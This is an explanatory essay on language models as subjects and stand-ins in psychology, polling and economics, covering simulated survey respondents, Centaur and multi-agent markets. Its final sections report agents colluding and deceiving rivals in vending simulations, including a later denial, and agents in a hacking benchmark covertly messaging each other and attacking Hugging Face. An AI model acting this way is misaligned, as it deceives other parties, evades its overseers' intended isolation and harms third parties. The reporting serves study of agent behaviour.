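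Testing a model on invented material can reveal that it is recalling a particular experiment. When the prompt named Asch's experiment and described the model as someone who values group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46 percent of the time on the textbook version but only 4 percent on the invented one, though the two versions may not have been equally hard for it. Even with invented material, a model may still draw on more general knowledge. The third effect in the table was larger for an invented scenario, so the model wasn't reciting a published figure, but it may have known how such experiments usually turn out. Bose proposes mislabeling the experiment, for example by calling a conformity test a study of anchoring, to see whether the model follows the label or the task.

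By this standard, the persuasion study looks fairly good, since its prompts didn't name the principles and used new wording. The study by Lehr and colleagues is more open to doubt, because they borrowed the offer of a free choice from typical dissonance experiments, and GPT-4o could have recognised the offer.

### Many runs of one model

A thousand conversations with GPT-4o mini measure precisely how one model responds to one prompt. They provide no evidence about how it responds to other prompts or how other models respond to the same prompt, so they are not equivalent to a sample of a thousand volunteers.

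Results depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Without any persuasion principle, GPT-4o mini complied with the lidocaine request between 0.7 and 99.9 percent of the time, depending on which of seven control prompts Meincke and colleagues used. That difference is about as large as the largest persuasion effect. Bose describes a study by Pagliaro that tested eight models for eleven biases. For most of the biases, prompt wording contributed more uncertainty than random variation did.

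More runs can't fix this, as a standard formula for the uncertainty of an average effect shows:

uncertainty² = τ²/*m* + σ²/(*mn*)

Here *m* is the number of wordings, *n* is the number of runs of each, τ is how much the true effect varies between wordings, and σ is the random variation between runs. Suppose τ is 20 percentage points and a thousand runs of one wording bring the second term down to 5. The uncertainty is √(400 + 5), or about 20 points, nearly all of it due to the wording. Splitting the thousand runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to √(40 + 5), or about 7 points. To generalise about models, researchers also need to vary the model, as Meincke and colleagues did in 2026.

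Repeated runs also make effect sizes look large. Suppose an essay moves ratings by half a point, and that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25 points across people but only 0.25 across runs of one model. Cohen's *d* is then 0.4 for the people and 2 for the model, although the shift is the same. So the very large effects that Lehr and colleagues report don't show that GPT-4o's attitudes are more changeable than a person's. Comparing shifts in points on the rating scale would be fairer.

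Some experiments make no sense with a single model. For example, people tend to overestimate how many others share their preferences. When Bose tried to test a model for this bias, the other participants were further runs of the same model, which mostly agreed with each other. The model seemed to make the opposite error, underestimating agreement, because the experiment had no real population to estimate.

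### What post-training might add

Post-training could produce some of these effects even if text prediction didn't. Raters who reward polite, cooperative answers might teach an assistant to give in to a friendly user, and raters who dislike gloomy answers might teach it to appear less neurotic.

To test whether an effect comes from human text or from post-training, researchers can run the same experiment on a base model and its post-trained version. If the base model shows the effect, human text is enough to produce it. If only the post-trained model does, post-training is the more likely cause. Meincke and colleagues and Lehr and colleagues tested only post-trained models. In a large comparison by Binz and colleagues, base models predicted people's choices slightly better than post-trained models did. This suggests that post-training isn't the general source of human-like choices, but it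 doesn't show where a susceptibility to flattery or authority comes from.

This control is awkward to apply to persuasion experiments because a base model hasn't been trained to refuse requests. Researchers would have to give it transcripts in which an assistant usually refuses, then see whether the assistant in the next transcript gives in to the same tactics.

Post-training can also make a model refuse to answer, which leaves gaps in an experiment's data. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of two groups who supposedly preferred different painters, a standard test of favouritism. In one version it refused 24 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time when the prompt gave it an agreeable or disagreeable personality. Comparing the remaining answers would therefore mean comparing differently selected samples. Bose almost missed the refusals because the software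 didn't recognise their curly apostrophes and counted them as formatting errors.

### Predicting an opponent

Psychologists often use stories about characters with false beliefs to test whether someone understands other minds. Language models can do well on these tests, but small changes to the stories can make the models fail. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that GPT models may be able to work out what people think, but may not do so spontaneously when the models are uncertain.

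*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) instead used games in which players must act on a guess about an opponent. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. An employee who notices frequent inspections should work. A more sophisticated employee realises that a run of work may lead the employer to stop inspecting, which makes it safe to shirk. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the employee's play, although the 67 human participants believed it was a person.

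GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned much less, averaging 18.5 points a round, until the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. Its average then rose to 27.8, also about the human level. This fits the suggestion that models sometimes have abilities they don't use unless prompted to.

However, a model can earn more without understanding its opponent better. The same instruction raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average from 14.2 to 22.4, though its predictions were worse than chance. It may have gained from varying its choices more, since groups that switched more often generally earned more.

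In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of different sophistication and did better than the 184 human participants. It probably didn't succeed through recall, because the opponents were adaptive and the researchers replaced rock, paper and scissors with arbitrary letters. Imitation of typical players doesn't explain the result either, since a model that imitated them should play about as badly as they do. GPT-5 seems to have learned a skill that people also have, and to use it better. Newer models have since replaced all the models in this study, so the low scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

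### Thinking as a person thinks

*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* reports that GPT-4 and people both did worst on open-ended questions. People were less confident on harder tasks, but GPT-4 was highly confident on all of them, a difference that could not be seen from accuracy alone.

*HumanLLM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can portray psychological processes that interact, such as an assertive character who becomes anxious when people are watching. The 244 traits and tendencies came from psychological research, and another model checked each performance against a list of expected behaviours. On a scale from −100 to 100 for how well the traits interacted, Gemini 3 Pro scored 85, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 80 and GPT-5 scored 43. GPT-5's low score is surprising, given how well it played against opponents it had to outguess. But the scores measure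 acting, so they don't show that a model shares the processes it portrays.

A harder test is whether a model can think through a new problem as a particular person would. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026), Gu, Liu and colleagues collected the papers of 217 AI researchers. They gave models a researcher's earlier papers and asked them to reason about a problem from that researcher's latest topic. The topic was new, so copying the researcher's old methods or vocabulary wouldn't help much. Another model scored the result from 1 to 5 on five aspects of thinking, such as how the researcher frames a problem and which approaches they avoid.

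The researcher's earlier papers raised the scores of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 by only about 0.04, averaged over the five aspects, compared with giving no papers. Someone else's papers lowered Llama's score by 0.2, and the researcher's actual reasoning on the new problem raised it by 0.6, so the scoring could detect relevant information.

The result resembles the failure to copy bloggers' style from a few of their posts. The failure may be partly due to the material, though, because a published paper's introduction is a tidied account of how its author reached an idea, often after years of work and several rounds of review. Researchers may also think differently when they change topics. Having the researchers' close colleagues attempt the same task could help show how much of the failure is due to the models.

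## Language models as stand-ins for human participants

To predict how people will answer a question, a pollster only needs a model that gives the same answers, whether or not it thinks as they do. Many researchers therefore ask language models what a particular person or group would say, instead of studying the models' own responses.

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 short backstories that included a person's age, race and politics, and compared its answers with those of real survey samples. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". In the same year, the economist John Horton proposed using language models as simulated economic agents, which he called *homo silicus*. If a base model has learned a mixture of many writers, a backstory should narrow that mixture to writers like the person it describes.

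### Two-hour interviews

A few demographic facts can fit millions of people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected much more about each person by having an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 recruited Americans for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked people for their life stories and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

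To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a prompt for GPT-4o and told the model to imitate that person. The participants and their simulated counterparts then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games and took part in five experiments.

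People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants repeated all of this two weeks later. The researchers divided the simulation's accuracy by the participant's own consistency:

normalised accuracy = (how often the simulation matches the person) / (how often the person repeats their own answer)

A simulation's score is the percentage of a person's answers that it matches, divided by the percentage that the person repeats when asked again. On average, the simulations matched 69 percent of answers and the participants repeated 81 percent, which gives a score of 0.85. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this figure is not the share of answers that the simulations got right. Random guessing would match 27 percent of the answers and score 0.33, so the scale doesn't start at zero in practice.

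Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and those given a paragraph the person had written about themselves scored 0.70. The interview therefore helped the simulations get roughly 11 more answers right in every hundred. Most of the benefit came from what people said rather than how they said it, since bullet-point summaries of the transcripts scored 0.83.

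Some of this is closer to careful reading than to simulation. Although the interview script wasn't designed around the survey, the transcripts contain direct answers to about a tenth of the questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four tenths. For example, a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work.

Park and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 and repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. Given only the interviews, the new model matched 69.4 percent of answers, hardly more than GPT-4o had. They had also removed 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview, which may have made the test harder. When the model also received the person's answers to other survey questions, it matched about three points more. This suggests that information about the person matters more than the model's capability.

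The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions in the economic games were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. A prediction that everyone would make the average choice would have been off by 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The simulated players' choices were also too close to the ones that would earn the most. The researchers suggest that an interview may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when something is at stake.

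### Too little variety

A simulation can get the average right and still give a misleading picture of an experiment. If its answers vary too little, Cohen's *d* will be too large, as it is for repeated runs of one model. Suppose a message raises trust in banks by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, both among people and among simulated people. If the standard deviation is 1.8 among people but only 0.6 among simulated people, then

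*d* = 0.3 / 1.8 = 0.17 for people, and *d* = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for the simulation

By a common rule of thumb, a researcher comparing two groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size *d*. If she planned her study from the simulation, she would recruit 64 people per group when she needs 576.

Simulated participants often give less varied answers than real people do. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) describes how Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five language models with surveys about expected inflation. The models' average forecast was within a percentage point of the human average. But 44 to 70 percent of people gave answers more than three points away from the most common answer, while almost no simulated participants did.

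The table shows some of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured with Claude Opus 5.5.

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

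Simulated people are too similar to each other, and their opinions are too consistent. A simulated conservative holds fewer liberal opinions than a real one may hold. The inflated effects in the last row probably have more than one cause. A spread of 0.70 would by itself make an effect look only 1.4 times as large, so either the simulated people varied much less in the experiments than in the survey, or they reacted more strongly to what the experimenters changed.

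The simulations still distinguished large effects from small ones fairly well. Across the five experiments, the simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of 0.92 when the model had both interviews and survey answers. Such simulations could help a researcher decide which of several experiments to run first, though five experiments are too few to be confident that they would.

Another test shows that a demographic description gives a model little information about an individual. Peng and colleagues had earlier found that simulations based on such descriptions resemble a generic person more than the individual they are supposed to represent, and Park and colleagues found the same. Their demographic simulations agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75 percent of the time and with the actual person 61 percent of the time. Simulations that used interviews and survey answers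 agreed with the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and with the actual person 73 percent of the time.

Kang and colleagues blame post-training for most of these problems. They argue that critics have mistaken lack of variety, bias and a tendency to flatter for limits of language models in general. In their tests on dialogue, base models predicted human text about as well as their own, while post-trained models predicted their own text very well and human text much less well.

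This is a good reason to try base models, but their results come from dialogue rather than questionnaires, so they don't show that base models would reproduce the spread of survey answers. Post-trained models also differ from each other. Park and colleagues found a loss of spread with Opus 5.5, but they report little of it with GPT-4o when it was given only demographics.

Another remedy is to train the model on the kind of data it should produce. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' interviews and their own answers. Across eight measures of distortion, the fine-tuned model closed a median of 69 percent of the gap between demographic simulation and real people, compared with 54 percent for Opus 5.5 with a detailed prompt. In the economic games, its predictions were off by 0.24 on average, somewhat less than those of the prompted simulations, but it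 predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Its choices were also still distorted, but toward generosity rather than toward earning the most.

### A poll of simulated Americans

Pollsters have asked many of the General Social Survey's questions for decades, so a model may be able to predict roughly how Americans answer them. Answers to questions about this month's news are harder to predict. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a test on nearly 300 questions from three surveys that Americans answered between January and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 played a "digital twin" of each respondent, using an extended profile of that person. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the comparison covered about 15,000 completed questionnaires.

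The twins' results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points, and by more than 15 points on about 28 percent of the questions. This doesn't contradict the 0.85 from the interview study, because the two studies measured different things. If 60 percent of people support a policy and every simulated person supports it, the simulation is right about 60 percent of individuals but overstates public support by 40 points.

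Errors of this kind were common. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98 percent of the twins said that China gains more than the United States from trade between them, compared with 42 percent of real Americans. The twins also tended to avoid the ends of scales. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, 40 percent of people but 3 percent of twins answered "not at all well".

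The errors were larger for some groups than others, averaging 16.1 points for Republicans, 13.6 for Democrats, 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for White adults. Percentages for small groups are less precise, which might explain part of the difference by race, but Republicans are not a small group. The error for the whole public, 12.4 points, was smaller than for either party, so the errors for the two parties must have partly cancelled out. That fits a finding in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups.

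Basing simulations on interviews may not make them equally accurate for different groups of people. In 2024 Park and colleagues reported that accuracy was more even across racial and ideological groups when they used interviews than when they used demographic descriptions. When they repeated the analysis with a newer model, interviews alone made no clear difference to the accuracy gap between ideological groups and widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. Adding survey answers reduced the ideological gap from 7.9 points to 5.2, which is also how much people's own consistency varied between ideological groups.

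The twins also missed changes in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) gives Trump's approval rating as 37 percent in January and 34 percent in April. Among the twins, it was 46 percent both times. The twins' results for Democrats were nearly right, but 88 percent of the Republican twins approved of him in each survey, compared with 72 percent of real Republicans in January and 69 percent in April. Only 3 percent of the twins said they had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25 percent of people. Some of these events happened after the model's training data ended, but Pew Research Center found errors on older topics too.

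Morris, Leff and Enns report a similar pattern in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Their simulator came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but it was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their report comes from Verasight, a survey firm, and Pew also polls real people, while three members of Park's team have since co-founded a company that develops simulations. These affiliations could affect how each group interprets its results, so the raw figures are more useful than the interpretations.

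Comparing a simulation with a simple guess is also useful. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) does this for survey questions that its model hadn't seen, taken from survey series that it had. About 4.5 percent of the model's predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones, compared with 5.1 percent for a statistical model and 5.6 percent for using the national result. The language model was more accurate, but most of its accuracy was available without it.

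### Choosing the set-up afterwards

A researcher building a simulation must choose a model, a prompt, a description of each person and a way of turning text into answers. These choices affect which results match those from people. According to Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 each came within five points of the human result on some questions, but often not the same ones.

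This makes it easy to find a set-up that seems to work. Suppose each set-up has a 10 percent chance of matching a known poll closely by luck. If a researcher tries twenty independent set-ups, the chance that at least one matches is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

A researcher who tries many set-ups may in good faith report the one that succeeded, although it would do no better than the others on the next poll. To avoid this, she can choose the set-up using one group of people or questions and test it on another. Park and colleagues registered their main analyses in advance in 2024, and in the revision they chose the model's settings using only 64 of the participants. Someone who buys a simulated poll usually can't check how many set-ups the seller tried.

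### Training a model on ten million choices

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) describes a model trained on the choices people make, whereas surveys mostly record what people say.

The researchers collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made more than ten million choices. In many of the experiments, people learn by trial and error, for example by repeatedly choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers wrote out each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, every choice and its outcome. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices, computing the loss only on the participants' responses. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small addition to the network, in this case 0.15 percent of the size of the original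 model.

They trained on 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested on the rest. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better. A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 percent (e^−0.44), and a loss of 0.58 to about 56 percent. The last column shows models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment.

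| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options, after training on tasks with two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | not tested |

Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Another test changed the story of a task. In the original, participants flew spaceships to planets in search of treasure, and in the new version they rode magic carpets. Centaur had trained only on the spaceship version but still predicted people's choices in the carpet version.

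The third comparison is less impressive than it looks because the psychologists' model was built for a choice between two options, and its settings came from such an experiment. On the new task, which had three options, its loss of 0.98 isn't much better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. A model built for that task would have been a stronger baseline. Centaur's improvement over ordinary Llama is more informative, since neither had been trained on the task.

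In all these tests, Centaur was given the participant's earlier choices in the same session. A model can predict people's choices quite well from such a record without capturing the reasons for those choices, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur complete some experiments from the start, feeding its own choices back to it. In one, its scores and its tendency to explore uncertain options were similar to people's. In another, Centaur learned by repeating choices that had been rewarded in some runs, planned ahead in others, and did both in others still, as different people do.

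### Does Centaur explain anything?

Critics dispute whether these results make Centaur a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) is about the limits of treating prediction as explanation, and another critique it cites calls Centaur "a model without a theory". A theory of memory should explain why people forget a long list and predict what would help them remember it. Centaur gives probabilities for people's responses, but its billions of parameters contain no explicit explanation of why people respond that way.

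Schröder and colleagues (2025) question the predictions too, in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They slightly reworded test items in ways that greatly changed their meaning. If a story said that a bookkeeper reported her mistake, for instance, replacing "reported" with "hid" should greatly change most people's moral judgement. On the reworded items, the answers of language models, including Centaur, differed notably from people's. Different models also disagreed with each other about new items.

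The magic carpet test doesn't answer this criticism. It changed nearly all the words but kept the structure of the problem, so it shows that Centaur can handle new wording when the problem stays the same. Schröder and colleagues kept nearly all the words and tested whether models respond to a small change in wording that matters. A model that relies heavily on familiar phrasing might pass either test and fail the other.

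Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of people doing the spaceship-and-carpet task. It predicted the scans better than Llama's activity did, although they had trained Centaur only on choices. In a second comparison, with people reading sentences, the improvement in correlation was only 0.007. Predicting brain activity from a network's activity shows that the two carry some of the same information, but not that they process it in the same way.

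A more persuasive reply is that a model without a theory can help researchers find one. Binz and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. From the data, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the rule that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. This rule fitted better than the original researchers' theories, scoring 181.7 on a measure of misfit (lower is better). But Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule missed some pattern in people's choices.

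In every choice that Centaur had predicted and the rule hadn't, the researchers found that people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores, one that counts every expert equally and one that gives each expert half the weight of the expert ranked just above. The new rule scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and can be written in one line of algebra. It is a candidate explanation of how people choose, and Centaur's predictions showed that the strict rule was incomplete.

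The method is limited by the range of its data. Binz and colleagues note that their collection mostly covers learning and decision-making, that its participants are disproportionately Western and educated, and that it leaves out information such as age and personality. Centaur may therefore be a good guide to how volunteers behave in a certain kind of experiment without being a good guide to how a particular accountant behaves at work.

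### Predicting people and resembling them

Claude Opus 5.5 simulated 1,052 people, who disagreed with each other about religion, race and government. It can't have held all their opinions itself. Prompted with each person's transcript in turn, a model might correctly predict that an accountant at a wholesaler would refuse to backdate an invoice and that her colleague would agree to do it. Neither prediction is evidence of what the model would do if it kept the wholesaler's accounts and was asked to backdate an invoice.

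These studies measure how closely a model behaves like people when asked to. Such imitation is useful to a pollster if it is accurate enough, and it shows that the network contains a good deal of information about people. It isn't evidence that the model has a person's preferences when nobody asks it to imitate anyone. In Sohail and colleagues' experiment, for instance, GPT-5 played rock-paper-scissors as itself and did better than people.

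A model's knowledge of people could still influence its own conduct. On the persona reading, the Assistant is a human-like character, so a model that expects honest accountants to give in under pressure might give in too. Researchers could test this by asking a model what an honest accountant would do in a series of awkward situations, then putting the same model in those situations as a bookkeeper and comparing its conduct with its predictions. A close match across many models and situations would connect the two kinds of likeness, which a score on a simulated survey cannot do.

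A system that is less like the person can even score higher. Suppose the accountant, when asked whether most people can be trusted, says yes with probability 0.8 and no with probability 0.2 each time. She repeats her own answer 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of the time. A perfect emulation would vary as she does, so it would also match her 68 percent of the time and have a normalised accuracy of 0.68 / 0.68 = 1. A program that always says yes would match her 80 percent of the time and score 0.80 / 0.68 = 1.18.

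## Markets and groups of language-model agents

Companies run groups of agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out long assignments. Unlike a pollster's simulated people, who never meet, these agents may trade, compete or share work. Economists and sociologists have theories about how people behave in such groups. If these theories also apply to agents, a company could use them to predict when its agents are likely to fix prices or jointly ignore their instructions.

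A theory of human behavior might also predict language-model agents correctly for reasons that aren't specific to humans. Shopkeepers raise their prices when their only rival closes, but so would any program that aims at profit. So for each result we need to ask whether a theory of human behavior would have predicted it, and whether a theory of any goal-seeker would have predicted it just as well.

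### What social science assumes

Suppose the wholesaler hands its buying and bookkeeping to fifty agents that all run on the same model. An economist predicting their behaviour would normally assume that each has stable preferences. A buyer that prefers cheap suppliers to fast ones in an English email, for example, should also prefer them in a French one. Models don't fully meet this condition. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that some GPT-4o players in repeated games cooperated more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin Chinese. People's choices depend on wording too, so this is a difference of degree. Models are more stable than people over time, because without retraining a model will give the same range of answers to the same prompt next year.

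The economist would also assume that the agents respond to incentives. A fine deters a person who wants the money for something else. An agent has no living expenses, so a fine deters it only if its instructions or training have given it a goal that the fine obstructs. An agent told to end the year with as much money as possible may respond to prices more consistently than a human buyer.

Reputation depends on lasting identity. A supplier that cheats loses customers because they remember its name. An agent, however, may lose all record of a deal when its run ends, and its owner can restart it under a new name. Reputation can therefore discipline agents only if somebody gives them a memory and a way to check who they are dealing with.

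Social scientists usually treat people as separate individuals who know different things and make different mistakes. Firms make the same assumption when they require two signatures on a large cheque. If both signatures come from copies of one model that have read the same documents, the second is a much weaker check.

An emulated accountant would keep her tastes, her wish for money and her memory of who cheated her, so most of these assumptions would hold for her about as well as they do for anyone. But copies of her would share her blind spots. If a company employed fifty of them and had one sign off on another's work, the second would tend to miss the same errors as the first, as would happen with copies of a language model.

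### Ten rounds with a partner who defects once

Game theory is a natural place to start because it makes exact predictions. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 kinds of two-player game, in every pairing and for ten rounds each. Every round, each model received a prompt with the rules and the history so far, then chose F or J, letters that don't hint at which choice is cooperative. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination.

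In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. With common textbook payoffs, both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does. If both know that round ten is the last, a player who cares only about points will defect then, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People often cooperate for much of such a game anyway.

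Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. It scored higher this way, because with the payoffs above, defecting against this partner for the remaining nine rounds earns 45 points and cooperating earns 27. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds.

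The model behaved differently when the prompt said that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and resumed cooperating in round three. People are also more forgiving when they know that others can slip, so a theory of human behaviour would have predicted the change. The change is harder to explain if the model only maximises points, because a player like that has no reason to resume cooperating when it knows which round is last. But the prompt also mentioned mistakes, and a network that predicts text could have learned that forgiveness usually follows them.

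The coordination games are harder for either theory to explain. Two colleagues want to have lunch together but prefer different restaurants, and neither benefits from eating alone. People who face this repeatedly tend to take turns. GPT-4 couldn't coordinate with a program that took turns, even though it lost points with every mismatch. The researchers' checks suggested that it could predict the other player's choice but didn't use the prediction. Asking it to state a prediction before choosing helped, and the same method later helped GPT-4.1 against a simulated employer.

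Developers replaced GPT-4 long ago, and not all models played as unforgivingly as it did. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?*, agents running on Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large became more cooperative over successive rounds. According to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models from different companies and generations have come to compete in similar ways but still differ in how they cooperate. We would roughly expect this if competitive games have a best answer that any capable player can find, while cooperation depends on what a developer has trained the model to do.

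### Forty groups and one name

People also settle on conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, without anyone choosing for the whole group. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which players meet in pairs, each picks a name from a list, and both score if the names match. A group can come to agree on one name even though each player knows only the results of its own games.

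*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) reports that groups of language-model agents also arrive at shared names. Sociologists could have predicted this from what they know about people. But the paper also includes 10,000 simulated runs of a minimal naming game whose players follow simple rules and have little or no psychology. Groups of these players can agree on a name too, which suggests that a convention needs little more than a tendency to repeat what has worked. They agree faster when the players start with a bias.

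The choice of name is less like human behaviour. All 40 groups settled on M over Q, X over Y, and Alice over Bob. They split only between F and J, with 24 groups settling on F, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 27 percent of the time. Human societies make different choices on arbitrary questions such as which side of the road to drive on.

Even a small shared bias could remove this variety. Suppose each of 24 agents picks M with probability 0.6 in its first game. M will then have an outright majority of first choices about 79 percent of the time. Agents that failed to match will be more likely to meet M than Q in their next game, so M's lead tends to grow, and the original bias continues to favor M. Copies of one model all share this bias, whereas in a group of people, one person's preference for M might cancel out another's for Q.

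In a version with the whole alphabet, agents favoured A before they had played, and their groups settled on A. A group of copies could also acquire a bias that its members didn't start with, if each reacted slightly more strongly to a success with one name than with the other. Because copies share these tendencies, forty groups of them are likely to vary less than forty human societies would. A wholesaler that installs the same agents in forty branches therefore shouldn't count on one branch finding a better way to label invoices.

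### Buying, selling and fixing prices

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft. Some agents act for customers and others for businesses, and they search, ask questions, negotiate and pay. The researchers compared the resulting purchases with ideal ones and tested how easily the agents could be manipulated. One weakness was a strong bias towards the first proposal an agent received, which rewarded businesses for answering quickly rather than for offering a better deal.

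Human shoppers, like the agents, often accept the first tolerable offer. Economists explain this by the time and effort of looking further, since visiting six shops takes an afternoon. An agent can read five more offers with very little effort, so this explanation doesn't apply to it, even though the behaviour looks the same. A capable goal-seeker would have read them all. A useful experiment would test whether agents, like people, search more when reading further offers takes less effort, or whether they take the first offer regardless.

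Price-fixing fits economic theory better. Andon Labs, which tests how AI models run simulated businesses, holds a competition in which each model manages a vending machine at the same location. Inc. describes a round in which Claude Opus 4.6 played against Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, telling one rival that it was already coordinating with another. According to Futurism, the price of bottled water rose to $3 and the model congratulated itself. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, then denied it months later in the simulation.

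A simplified example shows why a cartel is tempting and why it tends to break down. Two machines sell water that costs $1 a bottle to 100 customers a day. If both charge $3, each sells 50 bottles and makes $100. If one drops to $2.90, it gets all the customers and makes $190 that day. The other then retaliates, and in the price war that follows both charge $1.20 and make $10 a day. Suppose a seller values each day's profit at δ times the previous day's. It does better by keeping to the agreement if

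100/(1 − δ) ≥ 190 + 10δ/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of $100 a day from now on, and the right side is one day of cheating followed by a price war. The condition holds whenever δ is at least 0.5. In a simulation scored on the final bank balance, a dollar earned tomorrow counts as much as a dollar earned today, so δ is close to 1 and the cartel is worth keeping until near the end. (As in the ten-round game, a known last day weakens the agreement.)

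Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a round in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, but soon broke the agreement by selling below it. According to TechFeed, it finished with about $7,400, ahead of roughly $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

Economists would recognise all of this, but their theory applies to anything that seeks profit, and it has more difficulty explaining the models that refused to collude. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, and it was the only one of three models in the vending competition to propose fixing prices. Claude Opus 4.8 faced the same incentives in that competition but made no such proposal. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*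 reports that it called collusion "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also stayed honest, but it wrote that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

A profit-seeker might well avoid a cartel for fear of punishment, but not because cartels are wrong. Some human traders avoid cartels out of fear and some on principle, so a theory of human behaviour can account for both models. But it may not have predicted which model would give which reason, since this presumably depends on how Anthropic trained each of them. The organisers could test these reasons by announcing that nobody would punish collusion. A model that had abstained out of caution should then start to collude, while one that had abstained on principle should continue to abstain.

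These results may be a poor guide to how agents would treat real customers. Andon Labs notes that a model can excuse bad conduct if it thinks its actions don't affect real people. People who are honest in daily life bluff at poker for the same reason.

### The July 2026 incident

In the best-documented case of agents acting as a group, OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. In July 2026 it gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

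METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

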